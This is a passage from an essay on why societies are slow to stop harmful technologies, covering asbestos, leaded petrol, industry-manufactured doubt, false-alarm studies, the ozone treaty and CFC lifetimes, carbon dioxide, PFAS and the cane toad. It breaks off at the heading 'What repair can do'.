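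Meanwhile, doctors were finding cancer in people exposed to asbestos. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that long-serving workers at a factory in Rochdale had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. In 1960 researchers in South Africa described 47 cases of mesothelioma, a very rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. All but two of the patients had come into contact with asbestos, some of them as children playing on waste dumps. A few months of exposure seemed to be enough, and the cancer took about forty years to appear. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos was the cause.

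France banned asbestos in 1997, and a British ban took effect in 1999. The European Union gave its members until 2005 to ban it. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most uses in 1989, but a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban two years later. The agency tried again in March 2024 with a ban on white asbestos, the only type that companies still imported. The new rule gives some chemical plants up to twelve years to comply and does not require the removal of asbestos from existing buildings.

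Gee and Greenberg cite a forecast of 250,000 to 400,000 asbestos deaths in the European Union over 35 years from around 2000, or about 7,000 to 11,000 a year on average. The World Health Organization attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year worldwide to workplace exposure to asbestos.

The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. A Dutch study written for Greenpeace estimated that a ban in 1965, just after experts had accepted the link with mesothelioma, would have spared about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected between 1969 and 2030. On these figures, the 28-year delay accounted for nearly two thirds of the victims, or about 1,200 for each year the ban was delayed.

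### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors wanted a cure for engine knock, which happens when petrol ignites too early. Its chemist Thomas Midgley found that tetraethyl lead prevented it. Doctors had known since Roman times that lead was poisonous, and in 1922 a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would collect along busy streets. Midgley replied that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect, though he admitted the company had no experimental data. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* describes what happened next.

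In October 1924 a worker at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey began to hallucinate and died within days. Four of his colleagues also died, and another 35 had severe symptoms. At least six more workers died at plants owned by DuPont and General Motors. New York State banned the sale of leaded petrol, and in May 1925 the Surgeon General called a conference of industry representatives and public health experts. The conference lasted less than seven hours, and at the end the Ethyl Corporation, which the three companies had set up to make the lead additive, agreed to suspend sales while a scientific committee investigated.

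Leaded petrol came off the market about seven months after the New Jersey deaths, as a stop policy requires, but the halt did not last. The committee spent seven months studying 252 garage attendants, chauffeurs and factory workers, and reported in 1926 that there were "no good grounds" for a ban. It warned that longer exposure and wider use might give a different result, and asked for the research to continue with public money, but the government never provided any. Ethyl and General Motors conducted and funded all the research on the additive for the next forty years.

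*Ethyl lead gas history* (Kovarik, 2005) reports that about 90% of American petrol contained lead from 1930 to 1976. At the peak, cars in the United States put about 200,000 tonnes of lead into the air every year, and cars in Europe put out about the same amount. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, and most of Europe followed. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Leaded Gasoline Use in Vehicles Has Now Officially Ended Worldwide*, 117 countries still used it less than twenty years before it disappeared. The last service stations to sell it for road use, in Algeria, stopped in July 2021.

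Lead lowers children's intelligence, shortens their attention span and damages the kidneys, and most of these effects are permanent. American blood-lead levels fell from 1976 in step with the use of leaded petrol (*Lead in petrol*, 1990). When the last sales of leaded petrol ended, the United Nations Environment Programme claimed that this would prevent more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year and save $2.45 trillion (*Era of leaded petrol over*, 2021).

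Those figures are very uncertain. The financial estimate comes from a 2010 study led by scientists at a Californian university, according to East Coast Radio's *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings*. The Independent reported that UNEP's own director called it a "very, very ballpark number". The annual death estimate can't be applied to the whole century, because there were far fewer cars in 1930. But even if the true number were a tenth as large, each year of delay near the end would have meant about 120,000 deaths.

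### How long the delays were

| From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|
| *Asbestos* | | |
| Deane's report, 1898 | first British dust controls, 1931 | 33 |
| Deane's report, 1898 | British ban, 1999 | 101 |
| Survey of workers, 1930 | British ban, 1999 | 69 |
| Agreement on mesothelioma, 1964 | British ban, 1999 | 35 |
| Agreement on mesothelioma, 1964 | American ban on white asbestos, 2024 | 60 |
| *Leaded petrol* | | |
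| Worker deaths, 1924 | temporary halt, 1925 | under 1 |
| Worker deaths, 1924 | American phase-out begins, 1970s | about 50 |
| Worker deaths, 1924 | end of road use, 2021 | 97 |
| Conference, 1925 | end of road use, 2021 | 96 |

How much of this delay was decision lag depends on when the danger of asbestos was first recognized, and historians disagree about that. Gee and Greenberg count from 1898. Bartrip, in *Too little too late*, a history of the 1931 regulations, thinks this relies on hindsight. He argues that there were isolated references to the danger from the 1890s, but no compelling medical evidence and no sustained call for regulation until the late 1920s. On his account, the British government regulated asbestos almost as soon as it had good reason to.

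Bartrip may be right about the inspectors, who had many dusty trades to worry about, but his argument covers only the first 33 years. It doesn't explain the 69 years after the survey or the 35 years after experts agreed about mesothelioma.

The factory deaths proved that the additive in leaded petrol could kill workers who handled it in concentrated form, but not that exhaust fumes were harming children. Independent scientists produced good evidence of the harm to children only in the 1960s and 1970s, and the American phase-out began soon afterwards. Most of the American delay was therefore detection lag, and it was long largely because nobody outside the industry was looking. In countries that still sold leaded petrol after 2000, the evidence had been available to governments for decades, so the delay was mostly decision lag.

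### What counted as proof

British officials inquired into asbestos again in 1912 and 1917 and found too little evidence to justify further action. Yet by 1918 American and Canadian insurance companies were refusing to cover asbestos workers. Reasonable suspicion is enough for an insurer, which loses only one premium if it wrongly turns away a healthy worker. Governments usually want more evidence because they have to answer to owners and workers if they wrongly restrict an industry.

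With a slow disease, the evidence always reflects past exposure. Suppose a factory halves its dust every ten years, and the disease takes 25 years to appear. The patients doctors see in 1955 are ill from dust they breathed in 1930, when it was nearly six times as thick. The owners can truthfully say that conditions have improved greatly since then. Nobody can show that the 1955 level is dangerous until about 1980, when the owners can say the same thing again. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna", and trace the argument from Murray's evidence in 1906 to the end of the century.

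Healthy survivors also made the danger harder to see. When Gee visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union adviser, workers pointed to the fit old men who came to the annual pensioners' party, overlooking those whom asbestos had killed. Deane had described this mistake in 1898, and said that only comparative death rates would settle the question but that no inspector had time to collect them.

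At the 1925 conference, both sides understood that the outcome depended on who had to prove what. A doctor who had treated the poisoned workers wanted the petrol off the market until somebody conclusively showed that it was not poisonous. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in experiments. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department thought 27 months of public use would have revealed any poisoning.

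The committee's study could not have shown that the fumes were safe. Even if all 252 people had been breathing them and none had fallen ill, the risk could still have been as high as about 1 in 84, the 95% upper bound given by the rule of three. Seven months was also far too short to reveal harm from a poison that builds up slowly. The committee acknowledged much of this, but it treated the lack of proof of harm as a reason to let sales resume.

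The standard of proof also decided two later asbestos cases. The American judges who overturned the 1989 ban said that the EPA had not shown that milder rules would be inadequate. In 2001 the World Trade Organization, applying different law to much the same science, rejected a Canadian complaint against the French ban. It held that a country could act on a respected minority opinion among scientists and did not have to quantify the risk.

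### Doubt from interested firms

Some of the uncertainty was honest. In 1967 the *Lancet* called it "ludicrous" to outlaw asbestos in all circumstances, since asbestos might save more lives than it endangered, and it did prevent fires and improve brakes. The term "manufactured doubt" is reasonable only when a firm or its experts publicly questioned something they privately accepted, or arranged the research so that it was unlikely to find harm. Both happened with leaded petrol, and there is some evidence of the same with asbestos.

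Hayhurst was a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation when he wrote an unsigned editorial in a public health journal vouching for the safety of leaded petrol. A week before the conference, he wrote privately that he could "quite agree" with a colleague who wanted to keep lead away from the public, but that human progress could not go on under such restrictions. He may have believed this, but it was a political judgement that his readers took to be medical.

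General Motors also paid the US Bureau of Mines to test the additive on animals, on condition that Ethyl could comment on and approve the reports before publication. Even in internal letters, the Bureau had to write "ethyl" instead of "lead". Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, said he would take part only if the additive was not sold until it was proven safe. Soon afterward, he lost his contracts with the Bureau and Standard Oil.

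The industry's most effective tactic was probably paying for nearly all the research. Robert Kehoe, whose work led to the mistaken threshold for safe exposure, ran a laboratory funded by Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors. He compared workers who handled the lead additive with others at the same plant, found lead in both groups, and concluded that some lead in the body was normal. Critics objected that the second group was also breathing the fumes. Kehoe then tested farmers in a remote Mexican village and took the lead he found in them as confirmation, although he also found lead in their food and utensils. In the 1960s and 1970s, independent scientists showed that people were carrying hundreds of times more lead than people had before the industrial revolution.

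Any competent rival could have pointed out the error in Kehoe's method, and some did, but for decades no rival had the money to do better work. In 1936 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol, on the grounds that it was entirely safe.

The asbestos firm Turner Brothers had a similar advantage for a time. Three in-house studies found no excess of lung cancer among its workers, but the company doctor admitted that his knowledge of statistics was "nil". The firm brought in Doll, who found the tenfold risk. Its directors tried to suppress the result, but Doll published it in 1955, so doubt manufactured by the firm can't explain most of the delay that followed.

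### Sunk capital and substitutes

Asbestos was already in widespread use by the time the evidence about cancer had been gathered. Shipyards and arms factories used so much of it in the Second World War that the British government temporarily took over the manufacturer Turner & Newall to secure supplies, according to Prospect. Builders then put it into homes. Imports to what is now the European Union stayed above 800,000 tonnes a year until 1980, sixteen years after the agreement on mesothelioma.

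Investment of this kind can delay a stop even if nobody is greedy or dishonest. Suppose a harmful process costs 10 a year, 6 for the plant and 4 to run it, and a clean process costs 11, 6 for the plant and 5 to run it. Before anyone has built anything, the clean process is the better choice if avoiding the harm is worth more than 1 a year. Once the harmful plant exists, closing it saves only the running cost of 4, while the clean process would still cost 11, so switching makes sense only if avoiding the harm is worth more than 7 a year.

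Justifying a stop therefore now requires much stronger evidence, although the harm is the same. This is a numerical example of one side of the Collingridge dilemma, that a technology becomes harder to control once it is established. The threshold drops back to 1 when the plant wears out, so the end of a plant's life is a good time to stop. But if a company keeps adding new plants, there is never a year when most of them are old.

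Defenders of both products said that no substitutes existed. For asbestos, this was true of some uses but not most. American oil refineries were using mineral wool for insulation in the 1940s, and substitutes existed for most other uses by the 1970s. Gee and Greenberg blame the slow switch to substitutes partly on asbestos cartels and partly on the low price of asbestos. It was cheap because its makers did not pay for the illness it caused. They also warn that a substitute made of equally fine and durable fibres would probably cause cancer too.

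Alcohol was an alternative to lead in petrol. In 1921 Midgley drove to an engineering conference on petrol containing 30% alcohol and told his audience that it had "tremendous advantages and minor disadvantages". By 1925, after General Motors had invested in lead, he and his superior were claiming that no other known material would work. This reversal is hard to explain as an honest change of mind, but Midgley had also said that making enough alcohol from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon, so alcohol may have been technically sound but too expensive.

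Catalytic converters helped to end the use of leaded petrol in the United States. They clean exhaust gases, but stop working if the petrol contains lead. The Oxford Lead Symposium explains that the new cars therefore needed unleaded petrol, regardless of any concern about children's health. The EPA also justified its rules on health grounds, because it feared that engineers might invent a converter that tolerated lead. The industry fought those rules up to the Supreme Court and lost.

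### Concentrated costs and scattered victims

A ban has few losers, and they know exactly what they will lose. Suppose it would cost five companies £10 million each and spare a million people harm worth £100 each. The ban is worth twice what it costs. But each company has good reason to spend millions fighting it, while no member of the public would sensibly spend more than £100 supporting it. The European Environment Agency similarly says in the preface to *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) that the costs of prevention are usually clear and immediate, while the costs of doing nothing are vague and distant.

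Asbestos victims also fell ill decades after exposure. A British surgeon who died of mesothelioma at 47 had breathed the dust as a student, in tunnels under the hospital where he trained between 1966 and 1973. He could not have campaigned for a ban as a victim in 1967, because he didn't know he would become one. Workers who knew about the danger often needed the jobs and sided with their employers. Turner Brothers paid the widows of workers with asbestosis £1 a week, a rate that had hardly changed since the 1930s, and the company's yearly profits peaked at almost £9 million in 1965.

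In 1982 British television showed a two-hour film about Alice Jefferson, who was dying of mesothelioma at 47 after working for a few months at an asbestos plant. The government responded by carrying out recommendations that an official inquiry had made three years earlier. The epidemiologist Richard Doll complained that the film was emotional and unscientific. It added little to the science, but it showed viewers an identifiable victim rather than a statistic.

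The European Environment Agency concludes from its cases that a lack of political will mattered even more than a lack of reliable information. This conclusion fits asbestos after 1964, but it fits leaded petrol in the United States less well, because the industry's control of research prevented reliable information from being produced.

### Why uncertainty favours continued use

In *Uncertainty, Resource Exploitation, and Conservation* (1993), the ecologists Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters use the history of fishing and forestry to explain such delays in general. They argue that people inevitably overexploit natural resources, often until the resources collapse. In effect, they think people resolve uncertainty in favour of continued use.

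They argue that a valuable resource gives the people who exploit it political power, which they use to keep exploiting it. Scientists can't easily oppose them, because there is no second, identical ocean for comparison. Fish numbers also go up and down naturally, so the effect of fishing is hard to see until it is severe and perhaps irreversible. The industry resists experiments, which would mean catching fewer fish for some years with no guarantee of catching more later.

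Investment then grows unchecked in good years, but there is strong pressure against cutting it in bad ones. After several good years, owners buy more boats. When the catch returns to normal, they have debts and employees, so they ask the government for help. The subsidy keeps the extra boats fishing.

Early in the history of the Californian sardine fishery, state scientists recommended a yearly limit on the catch. The industry found other scientists who said it was virtually impossible to overfish such a species. The fishery collapsed, and in 1993 experts were still arguing about why. The Peruvian anchoveta catch fell from 10 million tonnes to almost nothing within a few years, and researchers could not agree how far to blame fishing or the climate pattern El Niño. Ludwig and colleagues conclude that scientists will never reach a consensus on such systems, even after a collapse, and that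 governments should act without one. They add that calls for more research may be delaying tactics.

*Incorporating Uncertainty into Fishery Models* similarly reports that officials given a range of estimates often set quotas at the risky end. Costanza (1993), in *Developing Ecological Research That Is Relevant for Achieving Sustainability*, agreed wholeheartedly, apart from one quibble, with the principles Ludwig and colleagues drew from their history.

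The word "inevitably" is too strong. Ludwig and colleagues themselves describe how managers let more Pacific salmon spawn and Alaska went on to have record catches, though favourable ocean conditions seem to have helped. Fishing also differs from selling a poison, because everyone accepts that catching too many fish is harmful and the dispute is about how many is too many. But in both cases, use continues unless somebody decides to stop it, so it lasts longer with every unresolved doubt. The 1926 committee asked for more research, and sales resumed without it.

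Even certainty about a harm does not always lead to action. Irrigation made the soil of ancient Sumer too salty for wheat about 3,000 years ago. In 1899 a scientist warned that planned irrigation in California would have similar effects, but the planners ignored him.

### The opposite mistake

If governments acted on every early warning, they would also stop technologies that would have done no harm. Wildavsky and More both thought this happened often. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), tried to find out how often. They searched books, articles and websites, interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm. Wildavsky was one of their main sources.

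A case counted as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", defined as a probability of at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. Reviews by international bodies were considered first, then national reviews, and then the research literature.

| How Hansen and Tickner classified the 88 cases | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
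| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | mobile phones |
| The risk was real | 28 | acid rain |
| No regulator acted | 11 | the MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | nitrites in meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | saccharin |

The four false alarms they accept are all American. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected southern corn leaf blight to ruin the harvest again, but the harvest survived. In 1976 the government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. About 40 million people were vaccinated before officials suspended the programme over a possible link with a rare nerve disease. In 1977 saccharin had to carry a cancer warning because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but the mechanism appears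 not to matter in humans. From the late 1960s the Food and Drug Administration held back food irradiation, which kills bacteria and which later reviews found safe for consumers.

Only two of these, saccharin and irradiation, involved restricting a technology. Planting more maize and vaccinating millions of people were large interventions that a cautious person might have opposed. Saccharin had to carry a label but stayed on sale, so irradiation is the only clear case on the list of a regulator holding back a harmless technology for years.

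Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their evidence refutes many of the stories about false alarms, but it supports their conclusion less strongly than it appears to.

If the 32 unsettled cases all turned out to be harmless and regulators had restricted every one, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36, or 41% of the total. The real figure is presumably well below that. But a strict standard of proof for harmlessness makes false alarms look rare, just as a strict standard for harm made asbestos look safe. It is hard to prove that something is safe, particularly after a ban has ended its use. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic.

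Some of the other classifications are debatable too, as Hansen and Tickner admit. They exclude American nuclear power partly because no law formally stopped new reactors, and partly because cost and waste were also reasons not to build them. Someone who accepts Parson's figures on deaths from coal could call the fear of nuclear power the most harmful false alarm of all. They also exclude the MMR vaccine because no government restricted it, but the scare still led many British parents to refuse it for their children.

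The study also can't include products that companies drop because they expect years of hearings, since there is no regulation to examine and nobody to complain. More was mainly worried about losses of this kind.

The 88 cases also don't show what would happen if regulators acted sooner. Suppose that missing a real harm is nine times as bad as a false alarm. It is then worth stopping any technology that has more than a 10% chance of being harmful, even though about nine in ten stops just above that limit would be false alarms. A regulator with very few false alarms may therefore be waiting too long. Hansen and Tickner suggest something similar, since they think that regulators have missed real harms by concentrating on avoiding false alarms. If so, quicker action would produce more false alarms than Hansen and Tickner found.

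### Whether the case histories are typical

Much of the evidence about delay, including the chapters on asbestos and leaded petrol, comes from two collections that the European Environment Agency published in 2001 and 2013. In every case in the 2001 volume, early warnings existed and nobody acted in time. The editors asked industry for examples of the opposite mistake, acting on a false alarm, and received no suitable ones, which led to Hansen and Tickner's study in the second volume.

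The agency asked experts on well-known hazards to look back for the earliest warnings. They will nearly always find one, because somebody has worried about almost everything. If 20 out of 1,000 warnings are correct, a historian who studies the 20 disasters will find that each had an early warning, and may conclude that society should listen to warnings. But an official who received all 1,000 would have found that 98% came to nothing. Bartrip's complaint about hindsight is about this difference between what the historian and the official see.

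The collections are more useful for explaining how a delay happens once a harm is real. They include internal letters, court records and unpublished research, which make it possible to tell honest doubt from manufactured doubt. But they probably exaggerate how long delays usually last, because a product withdrawn within weeks of the first good evidence, as thalidomide was in Germany, is less likely to be written up as a case history. The agency did include chlorofluorocarbons, which drew a much faster response than asbestos or lead.

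## Damage that continues after a stop

In 1987, two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, governments agreed to cut production of the gases that caused it. Countries have since phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. The hole still opens every southern spring, and in 2026 it was the largest in a decade, because the gases already in the air take many decades to break down.

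### Harm from use and harm from a stock

Some harms end when people stop using the technology, as car crashes would if everyone stopped driving. Others continue because they come from something that has built up over years of use. Ending the sale of leaded petrol did not remove the lead that traffic had already left in roadside soil, so the soil remained poisonous.

Suppose that additions to a stock end completely, and that natural processes remove the same fraction of what is left every year. The stock then shrinks like this:

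```
S(t) = S0 · exp(−t/τ)
```

*S0* is the stock on the day of the stop, *t* is the number of years since then, and τ is the average lifetime of a molecule in years. The stock falls by half in about 0.69τ years, and about 37% of it is left after τ years.

Manufacturers used the two main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), CFC-11 and CFC-12, in foams, refrigerators and spray cans. The 2022 edition of the official ozone assessment lists their atmospheric lifetimes as about 52 and 102 years, respectively. The executive summary of the next edition is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

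| Years after emissions end | CFC-11 remaining | CFC-12 remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 91% |
| 25 | 62% | 78% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 100 | 15% | 38% |
| 200 | 2% | 14% |

If the harm is proportional to the stock, the total harm after a stop equals τ years of harm at the rate on the day use ended, where τ is the average time the substance persists. For CFC-12, that is a century of harm at that rate, spread over several centuries.

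The formula also shows that delaying a stop lengthens the recovery. Suppose the stock is harmless below some level and has reached twice that level when emissions end. CFC-11 then takes 36 years to fall back to the harmless level, and CFC-12 takes 71. If a government delays the stop until the stock is four times the harmless level, those times double to 72 and 141 years. A ten-year delay in which the stock of CFC-12 doubles therefore postpones recovery by about 80 years, 10 for the delay and 71 for the extra gas.

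Reducing emissions of a gas may not stop it from building up in the atmosphere. Suppose factories have released CFC-12 at a steady rate for thirty years. Natural processes then remove only about a quarter as much each year as the factories add, so emissions must fall by three quarters to hold the amount in the atmosphere level. For CFC-11, they must fall by 56%. Halving emissions would therefore slow the buildup of both gases but not stop it.

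### From prediction to treaty

In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, worked out what happens to CFCs in the atmosphere. Manufacturers liked these gases because they are very stable, but this also means that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule, comes out of the reaction intact and destroys thousands more. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts, so its loss would harm even people who had never used products containing CFCs.

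Molina and Rowland predicted from known chemistry that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, before anyone had measured any damage. Their prediction is evidence against the premise that only trials can reveal a technology's harms. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans based on this work, but other uses kept growing.

But the forecast missed the worst of the damage. Scientists had expected the ozone layer to thin gradually over decades. In 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone above one of their stations was about two thirds as thick as in earlier decades. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but the software had flagged them as possible errors. The Ozone Secretariat explains that a ring of strong winds traps cold air over Antarctica, and clouds that form in the extreme cold amplify the destruction. The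 early models had not included these clouds.

Governments signed a general agreement, the Vienna Convention, in 1985. They adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while research flights were still collecting the measurements that would prove CFCs had caused the hole. The treaty originally required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, which by the calculation above would have left the stock growing. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 required a full phase-out instead. Rich countries completed it in 1996, apart from small exemptions, and developing countries in 2010.

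Laura Revell, a scientist quoted in Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025), says that continuing to emit ozone-depleting chemicals at the rate of the 1970s and early 1980s would have destroyed almost the entire ozone layer by the middle of this century. In a 2009 NASA simulation, two thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065 if production of these chemicals grew by 3% a year. By either estimate, the treaty prevented far more damage than remained after it.

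Luck also limited the damage to the ozone layer, because the chemical industry had built its refrigerants around chlorine rather than bromine, which destroys ozone much more effectively. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, thought bromine-based refrigerants could have caused an ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons by the 1970s, before anyone knew enough chemistry to explain it.

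### Why governments could stop CFCs

A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and one of them, the American company DuPont, made about a quarter. In 1975 DuPont promised in a newspaper advertisement to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting the ozone layer. The company itself would judge whether the evidence met that standard. In early March 1988, after the Montreal Protocol had been signed and three years after the ozone hole was reported, DuPont still told American senators that the evidence did not call for a halt. It announced a phase-out later that month, thirteen years after its promise, once an international panel had found ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well.

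Some uses had substitutes from the start, since a spray can could work with a pump or another gas. Substitutes for refrigeration were harder to find. DuPont cut back its research on alternatives around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when regulation seemed likely. So the supply of substitutes depended partly on whether industry expected a stop. A government that waits for industry to offer a replacement may wait a long time, as the history of asbestos also suggests.

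The treaty also restricted trade. Members agreed not to buy CFCs from non-members, and later not to sell them any, so a country that refused to join risked losing both customers and supplies. Developing countries received ten extra years to comply and money for new equipment from a Multilateral Fund. The fund still operates, and in November 2026 governments agreed to give it $695 million for 2027–2029, including $360 million in new money, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

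Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), one group of substitutes, also build up a harmful stock of their own. They are powerful greenhouse gases, though they do not destroy ozone. Governments agreed to reduce them in 2016, 29 years after the original treaty. World production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

### Waiting for the ozone layer

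WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the 2022 assessment, which projects that ozone will return to 1980 levels around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. In November 2026, The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* predicted that the Antarctic hole would recover "by the 2070s". Governments took two years to agree on a treaty after the hole became known, and another 23 to end CFC production almost everywhere, in 2010. If the Antarctic recovers in 2066, the damage will have continued for 56 years after that, more than twice the 25 years it took to end production.

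It is hard to tell from one year to the next whether the stop is working. In 2025 the ozone hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, with an average extent of 18.7 million square kilometres at the height of the season (IT-Online, 2025). The greatest mass of ozone missing on any day that year was 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010 (WMO, 2026). The next year's hole was a third larger, averaging about 25 million square kilometres. Chlorine had hardly changed, since the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere falls by about 2% a year at most, and that of CFC-12 by 1%. The difference was mainly due to wind, because the ring of cold air around Antarctica was unusually strong in 2026.

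The treaty's longer record is better than those two years, which alone would suggest that it was failing. NASA and WMO both report that since about 2000, ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole appeared. Paul Newman, who led NASA's ozone research for many years, estimates that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger at the chlorine levels of 2000.

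Real stocks also shrink more slowly than the formula predicts, because additions continue after the stop. CFCs still leak from old insulation and from refrigerators in landfills. Other emissions come from feedstocks, ozone-depleting chemicals that the treaty still allows manufacturers to use as raw materials for other chemicals. Negotiators allowed this use because they assumed that only about 0.5% of the amount produced would escape (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026, *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*).

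They also expected this use to decline. Instead it grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% now escapes, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Together these two errors make emissions about 19 times what they would have been if use had stayed at its 2000 level and the leakage assumption had been right. Reimann and colleagues calculate that current rates would delay recovery at middle latitudes by 7 years (range 6 to 11), to about 2073. Their date without the delay, about 2066, is much later than WMO's 2040 for the same regions. The two dates evidently measure different things, so only the length of the delay can be applied to WMO's date.

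### Carbon dioxide

The ocean, plants and rocks remove carbon dioxide from the air at very different speeds, so the gas has no single lifetime. A standard approximation, which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has used, divides each tonne released into four parts. Three decay with lifetimes of about 4, 37 and 394 years, and the fourth, about 22% of the total, does not decay on any timescale relevant to government policy. Under this formula, 41% of the gas is still in the air after a century, 28% after five centuries and nearly a quarter after a thousand years.

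The warming declines even more slowly than the carbon dioxide. After emissions end, the falling concentration of carbon dioxide tends to cool the surface. But the deep ocean absorbs less heat from the surface as it warms, and the two effects roughly cancel. MacDougall and colleagues compared 18 climate models in 2020 and found that, fifty years after carbon dioxide emissions ended, the temperature had fallen by an average of 0.07°C. The models ranged from a fall of 0.36°C to a rise of 0.29°C. Susan Solomon and three colleagues had concluded in 2009 that the warming would be largely irreversible for a thousand years.

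If the models are right, a complete stop to emissions would more or less end the rise in temperature, although people often assume that a great deal of further warming is already inevitable. The sea would still rise for centuries, and very little of what had been lost would come back. From January to September 2026 the world was about 1.47°C warmer than before industrialisation, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 reveals how climate risks outpace global action* (2026). Most of that warming would remain for everyone now alive and for many generations after them.

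The IPCC's best estimate is that every trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted causes 0.45°C of warming. At around 40 billion tonnes a year, each year's delay in stopping emissions adds almost 0.02°C. A year's delay in stopping CFC emissions also did more damage to the ozone layer, but the extra gas will mostly be gone in two or three centuries.

### PFAS

Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS) are thousands of synthetic chemicals found in products such as waterproof clothing, non-stick pans and firefighting foam. Their carbon-fluorine bonds are among the strongest in chemistry. Some PFAS break down into others, but no natural process effectively destroys the final products, so their lifetime in the environment, τ, is effectively infinite. The stock therefore equals everything ever released, and even small continuing emissions increase it.

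People's bodies clear PFAS slowly. In Ronneby, Sweden, foam from a military airfield contaminated the drinking water of part of the town until the authorities changed the supply in December 2013. Li and colleagues followed 106 residents and reported in 2018 that their levels of PFOS, one of the best-known PFAS, halved every 3.4 years, while levels of a related chemical, PFHxS, halved every 5.3 years. At those rates, ten years after the change, a resident would still carry about 13% of the original PFOS and 27% of the PFHxS. The groundwater had no similar way to clear the chemicals, and what people excrete goes back into the environment.

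The EU has restricted PFAS one group at a time, starting with PFOS and then PFOA, which the World Health Organization's cancer agency now classes as a cause of cancer in humans. Manufacturers replaced them with shorter molecules that were just as durable. An EU restriction on one group of these replacements, PFHxA and related substances, covers consumer clothing, paper food packaging and cosmetics from October 2026. The EU adopted separate rules on firefighting foams in 2025, giving some users up to ten years to comply. France banned PFAS in cosmetics and most clothing from January 2026.

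Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Norway proposed in January 2023 to restrict all PFAS, a family of about 10,000 substances. A single rule would prevent manufacturers from replacing each restricted substance with another PFAS. The EU's chemicals agency scheduled its committees' final opinions for the end of 2026, after which the Commission and member states must decide. Industry objects that PFAS are essential in semiconductors, medical devices and seals for chemical plants, and that many of the solid forms do not harm their users. Both points may be true of a particular product in use, but they have little bearing on harm from the factory that makes it or the dump where it ends up.

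### The cane toad

If the thing released can reproduce, the minus sign in the formula becomes a plus. The stock grows until it runs out of food or suitable land:

```
S(t) = S0 · exp(rt)
```

Here *r* is the growth rate. After a stop, *S0* is only the starting point.

In June 1935 sugar scientists brought 102 cane toads from Hawaii to Queensland to eat the beetles that were destroying sugar cane. They had some reason for confidence, because a decade earlier Australians had released a South American moth whose caterpillars cleared millions of hectares of invasive prickly pear. That method was so cheap because the moth spread by itself. The scientists bred the toads and released about 2,400 in August.

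The government suspended further releases late in 1935, after the entomologist Walter Froggatt warned that the toads might become as great a pest as the rabbit. It allowed releases again in 1936, and by the following year about 62,000 toads had been released. A permanent ban would probably only have delayed the toads' spread, because a female can lay tens of thousands of eggs in one clutch. If the population had doubled every year at first, the original 2,400 toads would have grown to 62,000 in less than five years without further releases.

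A common estimate is that the first 2,400 toads have become 200 million in ninety years. They did little to control the beetles, which live mostly high on the cane or underground. They are poisonous at every stage of life, and native predators such as the northern quoll, a small spotted marsupial, die from eating them. The toads have also become faster, because the longest-legged ones reached new territory first and bred with one another there. The invasion front advanced by about 10 kilometres a year in the early decades and by more than 50 in the 2000s.

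Some damage is still preventable. Fences around farm dams keep cane toads away from water in dry country, and scientists have taught some quolls to avoid toads with bait that makes the quolls mildly ill. These measures protect particular places or animals and need continued funding. Nobody has a method that would remove the toads from mainland Australia.

### What repair can do

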